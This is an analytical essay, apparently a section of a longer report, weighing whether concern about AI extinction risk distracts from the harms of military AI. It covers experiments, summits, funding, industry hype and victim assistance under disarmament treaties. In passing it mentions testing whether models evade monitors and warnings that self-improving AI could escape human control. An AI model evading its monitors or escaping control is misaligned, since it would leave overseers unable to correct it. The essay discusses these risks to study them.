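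A 2023 editorial in Nature argued, according to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI, which raises the risk of a catastrophic conflict fought with AI-powered weapons. If so, the talk would help cause military harm as well as draw attention away from it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI, and that the same surge made people worry more about extinction.

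### How large a share extinction takes

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay that lists military misuse among AI's present dangers, argues that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. The usual reply is that "AI governance is not zero-sum", as the youth group Encode Justice and its partner put it in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (October 2023). They proposed a licence that developers could obtain only by showing that a system was both fair and controllable. Both claims can be true, because more ministers can start working on AI even though each has limited time.

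Talk of extinction took up a noticeable share of political time in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, notes that the subject had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Extinction risk has also attracted money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is a large sum, but they do not compare it with spending on the harms of military AI, so they do not show what share of the total it makes up. According to Current Affairs, the Pentagon spent more than $3 billion on basic research in 2022, though not all of that was for AI.

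Signature counts give a rough idea of popular interest. The Future of Life Institute has collected 134,015 signatures for its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, almost four times as many as for its 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. However, people can sign both. TIME noted that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the scientists best known for warning about extinction, had signed the weapons letter.

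The share has also varied. Brookings reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025, and approves.

### What headlines do to readers' worries

The best experimental evidence is about the public and comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

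Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be consistent across topics. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

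The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This is what happened to them:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
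| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

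Only one of the seven estimates is a decrease, and it just misses the threshold. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi call the results for impact mixed. The third study is the better guide because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each kind. Its published figures imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about extinction.

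Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about AI's present harms. It is much weaker evidence about diplomats and funders. A participant can rate two worries highly, but a foreign ministry with one official for AI cannot send that person to two meetings at once, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. The experiment compared people who read the headlines with people who read nothing, so it did not measure what happens when a newspaper prints a story about extinction in place of one about Gaza. The immediate harms it described were bias, misinformation and job losses, and it is still unknown how a week of extinction stories would affect readers' concern about the bombing of homes.

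### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found little sign of distraction in policy, public interest or funding after extinction became a mainstream worry that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year as in its 2021 grant. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

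The review also used Google search data to estimate whether interest in extinction reduced interest in other subjects, and found no clear effect for most of them. According to the review, these estimates depend on strong assumptions because many things besides extinction affect what people search for.

The review's evidence on weapons is thinner and less reassuring. After extinction became prominent, searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation and searches for "AI ethics" by a full standard deviation, but searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by half a standard deviation. The review does not attribute this fall to talk of extinction. Its model estimates the effect at +0.1 standard deviations, with a range from −0.16 to +0.30, which is compatible with a small effect in either direction or none. Still, the general finding that present harms gained attention in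 2023 does not hold for the one military topic in the data. The grants in the review do not fill this gap, because their recipients work on matters such as discrimination rather than disarmament.

Later data are patchy. Campaigners interviewed by the Harvard clinic did not blame AI safety for their loss of funding, and the growing number of states that accept the draft rules on autonomous weapons shows that diplomats are still discussing the subject. This evidence cannot show whether support for the rules would have grown faster without talk of extinction.

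Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They reconstruct it as the claim that extinction talk increases hype, gives technology executives more influence, prompts public debate about future risks, and leads to laws about future systems, all of which distract from present harms. Against the claim about laws, they point out that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is a fair reply to the worry that politicians have forgotten deepfakes, but it does little to address concerns about military targeting, because none of their examples of attention to present harms involves an army.

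They also concede that talk of extinction could cause "some" distraction, and that different risks can call for different measures. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the examples but does not make them wrong.

### Two summits and a vote

Governments held separate summits in 2023 on military AI and on the most capable civilian models. The first, REAIM, met in The Hague on 15–16 February. The second, the AI Safety Summit, met at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November, in the fourth week of the war in Gaza. Boulanin notes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the Bletchley summit did not address military use at all.

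Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* describes an open letter, published before the summit began, in which more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and Privacy International, called the event "overly focused on speculation". The complaint had some basis, since by the 2023 review's count three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that people need not lose sleep over extinction but that its consequences would be "incredibly serious". He also boasted that the £100 million for a new taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety.

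But the harms the letter named were dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. If Sunak had added a roundtable on each, the summit could still have ended without discussing targeting. Boulanin adds that observers saw Bletchley's narrow focus partly as an effort to avoid competing with existing talks on military AI. This looks more like a division of labour than a distraction, although it helps the victims of military AI only if those talks achieve something.

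Talks on military AI did grow. The REAIM summit drew 2,500 people and representatives of 80 governments, whereas the expert group on autonomous weapons usually has about 200 participants. The wave of concern about extinction did not lead to the summit. The Dutch parliament had asked for such an initiative in 2021, and the summit took place a month before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter.

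According to Boulanin, however, the pause letter and the release of ChatGPT were the two events that helped put AI on the UN Security Council's agenda. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Members talked mostly about the misuse of chatbots and similar tools, but they also discussed AI in nuclear command and control. In this instance, talk of extinction helped bring a military danger before the Council.

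On 1 November 2023, the day the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, to put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda. Britain, which was hosting the summit, voted in favour.

Boulanin writes that for a decade, until 2023, diplomats discussed AI and security almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. The share of attention given to those weapons therefore fell, but by at least one measure, meeting time, the amount did not. The expert group in Geneva met for ten days in 2023, and states then gave it 20 days over the next two years, the same rate. Attention to other military uses of AI rose from almost nothing.

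This is better evidence that attention to extinction and attention to military AI grew together than that they competed. ChatGPT probably did more than either camp to cause that growth, by making politicians notice AI in general. Military AI might still have received even more attention in 2023 if heads of government had been less interested in extinction.

### Would armies have received the attention?

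Much of the evidence counts against the third premise. If extinction were off the agenda, the critics quoted above would mostly want to discuss bias, jobs and misinformation. The Paris summit offers a rough test, since policymakers gave less time to existential risk in 2025. The UN had already begun its work on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, so that shift did not prompt it, and the UN's exchange in June 2026 left little time for proposals on new rules. One case proves little, but policymakers did not visibly spend whatever time the Paris summit freed on military harms.

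An article in Current Affairs attributes the neglect to funding instead. Many AI researchers and companies take money from the Pentagon, and people seldom describe their funder's purpose as a harm. If funding is the main cause, researchers who stopped worrying about superintelligence would find another subject that did not offend the Pentagon. The article gives examples of the funding, including a grant of about $13.4 million to Carnegie Mellon University, but no evidence that the money changed what anyone chose to study.

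Even the weapons that get attention still have no treaty, as the Review Conference of November 2026 showed. More press coverage might have embarrassed some governments, but it would not have changed the rule that lets one state block the others.

People who worry about extinction have also drawn some attention to weapons. Without that worry, there might have been no Future of Life Institute to produce the 2015 letter or *Slaughterbots*. But their interest is selective. The 2023 letter with Encode Justice lists bias, disinformation, damage to democracy and lost jobs as AI's present harms but omits military targeting.

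The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, comes closer to joining the two causes. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, and asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people signed it at the start, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). An explanatory note on the campaign's website gives examples of possible red lines, including a ban on using weapons to kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability".

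The signatories come from both sides of the argument. Hinton, Tegmark and the Center for AI Safety signed, and so did Peace Movement Aotearoa, a New Zealand peace group. Other signatories include Connected by Data, one of the three organisations that coordinated the open letter against Bletchley, and the scholar Kate Crawford, who co-authored a 2016 article that Hoes and Gilardi cite as an early source of the worry about distraction. These signatories evidently think people can campaign against extreme risks without neglecting present harms.

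The call offers victims of military AI less than it first seems to. According to the note, the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular red line, so the ban on weapons is only an illustration. Like the proposed treaty, the ban would probably not cover a program such as Lavender. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), a follow-up by one of the organisations behind the call, makes autonomous weapons and military escalation one of its seven themes, alongside loss of control. After the result in Geneva, states will not have a treaty on autonomous weapons by the call's deadline.

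The third premise is more plausible for technical researchers than for diplomats. Someone who can test whether a model evades its monitor could probably learn to test how often it gives a false coordinate. If students choose a thesis on superintelligence over one on weapons, the two subjects are competing for researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues noticed an imbalance of this kind. A few hundred people would make a large difference to a field as small as the independent testing of military AI.

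### Which deserves more

Critics usually defend the fourth premise by appealing to urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the Center for AI Safety's statement, argues that other AI risks are as important and "much more urgent", and that a "rogue human" using AI will be able to do harm long before a rogue machine can. This argument fits military AI well, since armies already use it.

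Brookings also relied on the claim that there was plenty of time. In July 2025 it said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. This weakens the case for postponing work on extinction risk, though present harms are just as urgent as before.

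Catastrophic-risk advocates tend to reason from expected value, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Loi and colleagues object that this lets a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else once the calculation includes endless future generations. But a tiny chance carries great weight even if the calculation includes only the about eight billion people alive today. A one in 80,000 chance of killing all of them has the same expected toll as the certain death of 100,000 people. Anyone who reasons this way and thinks the risk of extinction is even 1 percent will rank it above every present use of military AI.

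But a funder has to rank projects rather than dangers. A grant that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected eight lives. The same grant would do more good if it paid for a check that stopped one mistaken air strike on a family of ten. Nobody can measure a reduction in risk that small, and it is hard enough to show that a new rule prevented a strike. The fourth premise therefore depends on how much a particular project would achieve, and neither the critics nor the advocates have published much about that.

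Loi and colleagues also reject the way longtermists weigh harms against benefits. They hold that people have rights that no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh, and that longtermists will always let future benefits outweigh present harms because their calculations exclude such rights. This criticism may apply to strict longtermists, but not to everyone who signed the red-lines call.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

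The general claim that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from military harms is not well supported. A narrower claim is easier to defend, which is that one subject can displace the other within a single summit, grant programme or newsroom when the number of places is fixed, both subjects are eligible and the same people choose between them.

The Bletchley summit only partly supports the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It had four roundtables on risk, so each one about extinction left less time to discuss discrimination, and trade unions and digital rights groups had good reason to feel displaced. But the summit excluded military uses from its scope. A campaigner against AI targeting could reasonably object to that exclusion, but the hosts might have made it even if nobody had been worried about extinction.

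AI companies are a more promising place to look for this effect. A company that sells a model to an army has one safety budget, and its staff must decide whether to test for loss of control or for mistakes in choosing targets. Loi and colleagues examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements in August 2025 and found substantial hiring for what they call speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on effects on society. Job advertisements are a crude measure because they don't show whom a company already employs. A safety budget broken down by type of test would settle the question for that company.

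Whether talk of extinction draws grants away from campaigns against killer robots depends on what donors would otherwise support. A donor who wants to prevent extinction may fund pandemic preparedness if AI safety is not an option, in which case funding AI safety takes no money from the campaigns. The two compete for grants only where a foundation has a general AI programme open to both.

News coverage of extinction can displace coverage of military harms or accompany it. Jacobin notes that major outlets ran many articles in 2023 such as "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?", and reporters writing these have less time to investigate air strikes. But when AFP covered the red-lines call, its first examples were AI in command of nuclear arsenals and lethal autonomous weapons, so the same story covered both subjects. A researcher could test for displacement by checking whether a newspaper published fewer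 articles on military AI in the weeks after a major extinction story, such as the May 2023 statement, and whether the same reporters later made up the difference.

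## Does talk of extinction serve the AI industry?

Critics who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often add that AI companies profit from it. They may mean any of three things:

- **Hype:** a company that calls its product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is.
- **Authority:** people who tell stories about the end of the world gain a say over what everyone else should worry about.
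- **Race:** fear of a rival's superintelligence justifies building it first and arming the state with it.

These claims need different evidence. A company could frighten customers into buying its products without gaining any authority over policy, and a general could want to develop superintelligence before China does without having heard any company's marketing.

### Danger as advertising

The columnist Brian Merchant made the hype claim in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (March 2023), just after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was selling. Merchant thought such remarks helped sales in two ways. Curious people would try a service that sounded frightening, and businesses, which would probably bring in most of the money, would buy it for fear of falling behind competitors. He took the second idea from the historian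 David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely to avoid missing out, whether or not the machines were useful. Merchant added that a company that was sincerely worried would not have let Microsoft build its model into a search engine.

By the autumn of 2026, the charge that talk of extinction serves the AI industry was common. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster help sell the technology. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, went further and called extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. This is historically wrong, because Butler and Turing imagined machines taking over long before there was an AI industry to benefit.

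Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first withheld for fear of misuse. QOSHE's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), a repost of a BBC article, reports that OpenAI released the model months later and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards called the fears "misplaced". In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was good at finding security flaws, and Altman accused his competitor of "fear-based marketing". The linguist Emily Bender attributed such announcements to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). But a cautious developer who overestimated the risk would also have withheld GPT-2 and then released it, so the episode shows that the warning was mistaken but not why OpenAI gave it.

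Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers think AI more capable of causing harm, which is some evidence that the advertising could work. Warnings have not scared investors away either. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised more than $81 billion, the most in any such sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). Nobody knows whether the warnings increased that valuation, because Anthropic's models had also become much better and investors would have paid for that anyway.

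### Schwarz on techno-eschatology

Elke Schwarz makes the authority claim and traces it through eight centuries. Schwarz uses "techno-eschatology" for the mixture of technological visions with religious ideas about judgement, salvation and people rising above human limits. Eschatology is the study of the end of things, which in Jewish and Christian tradition usually means death, judgement, heaven and hell. The fullest historical account is Schwarz's essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection on AI and war.

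Believers once thought that only God could reveal how the world would end. Schwarz dates the change in this belief to the early thirteenth century and the ideas of Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who found in scripture a timeline running from the Father to the Son to the Holy Spirit. If history moved through stages, scholars could work out what came next, and people could hasten it by improving themselves and their societies. Later generations saw technology as the means of reaching that better world. Schwarz relies on another book by Noble, *The Religion of Technology*, to argue that religion and engineering in the West share a history.

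In the 1990s, enthusiasts expected the internet to bring a moral revolution and a global village. Predictions about AI now range from "massive prosperity", in Sam Altman's words, to human annihilation, in Elon Musk's. Schwarz argues that people who make either prediction treat AI as a force with a will of its own and omit that they are building it.

According to Schwarz, these stories have political power because they raise the standing of people who claim to know the future. An executive who predicts the end of the world also gets to say what would prevent it, including what the armed forces should buy. The stories also stifle debate, because people who believe that AI will bring either doom or salvation, whatever they do, stop asking whether they want AI and who would gain from it.

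Schwarz then turns to violence. Apocalyptic movements have often seen destruction as a way to purify the world, and Schwarz worries about similar language from companies that sell military AI:

- Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which builds Maven, has called the company a cult.
- Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, has mused about God's plan for a technological future.
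- Palantir's chief technology officer wrote 18 theses for a "Defense Reformation", in imitation of Martin Luther, in response to what he saw as an undeclared emergency.
- Katherine Boyle, a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril, wants America to "win a war against evil ideologies".

These quotations show that some people in the arms business like religious language. They are weak evidence about warnings of extinction, because none of the four people quoted was warning about superintelligence. A better example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has both warned of catastrophe and gone into the weapons business, though a single case doesn't establish a pattern. Schwarz quotes his warning that AI could kill or harm "many, many, many, many people", and another essay in the same collection reports that his company White Stork has tested AI-guided drones on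 the front in Ukraine.

The history is limited in a similar way, because it may explain why stories about AI and the end of the world persuade people, but a story that resembles a religious one can still be true. The comparison with religion also predates the current AI boom. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council draws on Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", which discussed the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Both men were promising a technological paradise well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so company valuations cannot fully explain such stories.

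A prediction does not always give its author special power. Campaigners gained little authority from Human Rights Watch's 2012 forecast of autonomous weapons, because anyone could examine the same drones and research programmes. Schwarz's argument applies best when outsiders cannot check the claim. This is often true of AI companies' claims, since only the companies have full access to their unreleased models. In the article that QOSHE reposted, the philosopher Shannon Vallor makes the related point that if AI seems almost supernaturally dangerous, people feel that only the companies can protect them from it.

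Some people suspected in 2023 that this authority would help AI companies shape the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) compared the companies with social media firms that had called for regulation and then gained a say in writing it. Anthropic has since had some influence of this kind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the company refused to support California's AI safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed key provisions. But companies that never mention extinction also lobby successfully, so money and expertise may explain as much of this influence as warnings of extinction do.

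### Racing to build it first

The race claim is the strangest of the three because it makes the danger of superintelligence a reason to build it quickly. If superintelligence might kill everyone, the natural response is to avoid building it. Anyone who wants to build it first must also believe that a rival will build it otherwise, and that the rival's version would be more dangerous.

Even then, racing may not help. Suppose a reckless country would build superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a careful one with a 10 percent chance. If the careful country races, it has an even chance of finishing first, but haste adds five percentage points to both risks. The overall risk is the average of 15 and 25 percent, which is 20 percent, the same as if the careful country had stayed out. Racing lowers the risk only if the careful country is much safer than its rival or very likely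 to win, and its developers are poorly placed to judge either.

Some executives have made this argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the extinction statement in 2023. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies develop powerful AI before their adversaries and use it to gain military superiority. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued in The New York Times in July 2023 that America should build AI weapons because its adversaries would not stop to debate them. But Karp was resisting calls for caution, and the danger he described was mostly ordinary military defeat.

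Ray Acheson's submission for WILPF offers profit as a simpler explanation. Acheson traces the growth of Anduril, which started in 2017 with border security work, built surveillance towers along the US-Mexico border, and then won contracts for surveillance and attack drones. By early 2025 it was planning a billion-dollar factory that might produce tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year. Acheson argues that companies with shareholders to satisfy will keep finding new uses for the same technology, from policing migrants to killing people abroad.

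Acheson cites estimates that venture capital firms put nearly $100 billion into military technology start-ups from 2021 to 2023, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company won about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022. Those three companies won that money before the extinction statement of 2023, so they evidently did not need talk of superintelligence to sell to militaries.

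Governments have not needed talk of extinction to invest in military AI either. France set up a military AI agency in 2024 with a budget of €300 million a year, and its engineers work on countering drones and summarising long documents. South Korean arms makers are investing in software to fly aircraft, and a Chinese arms executive predicted in 2020 that battles might have no human fighters as early as 2025. All these buyers and sellers want an advantage in the next war, which is enough to start an arms race. Acheson's evidence therefore supports the complaint about profiteering but weakens the claim that fear of extinction drives it.

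Acheson also quotes Dan McQuillan, who wrote *Resisting AI* and thinks military AI is dangerous because it works badly, which is almost the opposite of what the companies warn about. A program that generates false information is of little use to a hospital or a factory, but an army that regards the people killed by mistake as "a bonus" can still use it.

"Bonus" is too strong a word for the best-documented case, the Israeli army's use of Lavender. According to its officers, the army accepted mistakes for the sake of speed, but it also wanted to save bombs, which gave it some reason to avoid errors. Still, McQuillan's main point requires only that the army was indifferent to mistakes. A payroll department could not function with a tool that is wrong one time in ten, but the army reportedly used Lavender at that error rate because the people its mistakes harmed had no way to complain.

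McQuillan's view also fits the hype claim. If an unreliable program has a reputation for near-superhuman intelligence, officers have more reason to trust it without checking. This is probably the most direct way exaggerating AI's power could get civilians killed.

### Warnings, weapons policies and contracts

If companies warn about extinction in order to sell, their record with armies should contain some sign of it. These are the main dates:

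| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google promises not to build AI for weapons, after employees protest against its work on Project Maven for the Pentagon |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the extinction statement |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still forbids using its models to develop weapons |
| November 2024 | Anthropic joins Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies; Meta opens its Llama models to American military users |
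| December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril agree to work together on defences against drones |
| February 2025 | Google deletes its 2018 promise |
| June 2025 | The Pentagon awards OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon announces agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause development unilaterally; American planners start using Claude in the war on Iran |

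Within about two years of the 2023 warning about extinction, all three companies had opened their models to military work or widened what they allowed. Two people who signed it, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote the blog post that accompanied Google's change of policy. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security. Any fears they had about superintelligence did not make them want to keep AI away from armies. Critics can fairly conclude that signing such a warning is very weak evidence of how a company will treat people in a war zone.

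The dates are much weaker evidence of why the executives signed. An executive who had invented the danger to impress customers would have taken the contracts, but so would one who sincerely believed in it and thought democracies had to stay ahead. Meta offered its models to the same customers in the same month as Anthropic, even though its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, had publicly ridiculed the fear of extinction. That suggests competition and money were sufficient reasons to make such an offer.

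The contracts are also small for companies of this size. The Pentagon's $200 million ceiling is about one four-hundredth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. If warnings about extinction make money, they do so mostly by impressing investors and business customers, as Schwarz and Merchant argued.

Behaviour that costs a company money is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons brought it into conflict with the Pentagon in early 2026. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June the company asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. But such a slowdown costs Anthropic no money until the other developers agree, and four months earlier it had dropped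 its promise to stop on its own. In 2015, before OpenAI had a product, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

### Warnings aimed at the companies

Many of the people who warn about extinction do not work for AI companies, and some have given up good positions to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to be free to talk about the dangers. Advocacy groups have their own interests, since alarm can bring in donations, and in 2023 the Los Angeles Times reported a complaint that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. But taking money from donors who support the warnings is different from making money by selling AI.

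On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a demand that would badly hurt the leading companies. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. They also require "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction stories always stop debate, because the signatories are asking the public whether anyone should build the technology at all.

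One signatory was Beatrice Fihn, the former leader of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and the treaty banning them. A leading figure in humanitarian disarmament has therefore supported a call that rests partly on the fear of extinction. The Future of Life Institute also counted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories, but the notable names it announced do not include the three chief executives who signed the 2023 statement. That statement was one sentence long and committed them to nothing, whereas this text would have stopped a large part of their business. The contrast supports the critics' suspicion of the executives, but it also shows that the wider movement is not working for them.

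In November 2026 catastrophic-risk advocates turned against Anthropic, the AI company best known for its warnings. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' case includes Anthropic's weakened commitments, its lobbying against safety bills, and its pitch to investors that self-improvement is a core advantage.

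Much of this is the same accusation of hype, but made by people who believe in the danger. Max Tegmark, who signed, complained that Anthropic's executives warn the public about extinction and then boast to investors about the same technology. Marx sees a similar contrast as a reason to doubt the danger, while Tegmark sees it as proof of recklessness. Evidence that a company profits from a warning cannot show which of them is right.

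An unusually broad coalition signed the statement. At least four of its members had also signed the 2023 statement: Dan Hendrycks, Laurence Tribe, Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin. Other signatories included Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to accelerate AI. Some signatories would benefit commercially if Anthropic were embarrassed, including Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The text does not mention Iran, targeting or weapons, although American planners had been using Claude in a war that year. The company's critics therefore paid no more attention to people harmed by air strikes than the company does in its own warnings.

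A warning can also be true whoever gains from it. A firm that sells flood barriers profits from forecasts of heavy rain, but those forecasts may still be right. The profit is a reason to give the firm's own word less weight. If an AI company would predict disaster whether or not the danger was real, its prediction is no evidence of danger. The public then needs evidence that does not depend on the company's word, such as experiments that outsiders can repeat.

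### Powerful models and bad evidence

In 2023 critics could plausibly say that AI's power was mostly hype. Merchant quoted the researcher Timnit Gebru, who said that claiming "human-competitive intelligence" for language models was one of their biggest harms. Over the past year AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, so that part of the critique is out of date. Companies may still exaggerate what a particular product can do, but the technology is powerful.

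This does little to answer McQuillan's argument about targeting. Proofs are easy to check, but an officer with a list of suspects often cannot independently verify who is a militant. A more intelligent system cannot supply facts that the data do not contain. Even a superhuman analyst with only phone data could mistake a fighter's brother for the fighter.

The problem is worse when the people a program is looking for are rare. Suppose 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants, and a program recognised 95 percent of them while wrongly marking only 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly mark 28,500 militants and wrongly mark about 22,700 other people. About 44 percent of the names on its list would be wrong, which is the figure a family living with someone on the list would need to know. A company could still truthfully advertise to an army that the program had judged nearly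 99 percent of the population correctly.

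## Identified victims and humanity as a whole

The third objection to talk of extinction is that people who speak for humanity as a whole leave out the particular people whom armies kill and injure with AI's help. A disarmament campaigner would want to hear from a victim's family before hearing from a company. The objection concerns whose suffering counts, who gets to speak while governments make the rules, and who receives help afterwards.

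### What states owe to victims

Most arms treaties contain only prohibitions. But Article 6 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each party "in a position to do so" to assist with the care, rehabilitation and social and economic reintegration of mine victims. That wording lets each government judge what it can afford, and the treaty does not define "victim".

The 2008 cluster munitions treaty defines victims more exactly. Its definition, quoted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Victim assistance*, covers everyone who has died or suffered physical or psychological injury, economic loss, social marginalisation or a substantial loss of rights because of the weapons. It includes affected families and communities, so a widow is a victim even if she was miles away when the bomblet exploded. Article 5 entitles victims to medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and help in returning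 to work and social life. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Treaty obligations*, each government must also draw up a national plan, put someone in charge of it and consult victims. The Austrian diplomat Markus Reiterer (2011) called the treaty a milestone for humanitarian disarmament.

The duty to assist victims falls on the state where they live, whoever dropped the bombs. A working paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2014) acknowledged that this is a substantial burden for affected countries, which other parties must share if they can. The arrangement lets a survivor get an artificial leg without waiting for the attacker to admit anything, though it looks unfair. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation* (2019) explains that Article 6 of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons gives similar rights to people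 affected by the use or testing of those weapons. *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), from the British security think tank BASIC, describes such articles as distinctive because they oblige states to act. However, this assistance is not compensation and does not settle who was to blame.

Survivors also campaigned for these terms. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who lost his arms and legs to a cluster bomblet in 2000, lobbied governments during the talks that led to the 2008 treaty. Testimony like his both moved and informed diplomats. People who live among unexploded bomblets know things that an air force's count of bombs dropped doesn't show, such as which fields they have stopped ploughing and how an amputation affects a family ten years later.

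### Witnesses who cannot see the software

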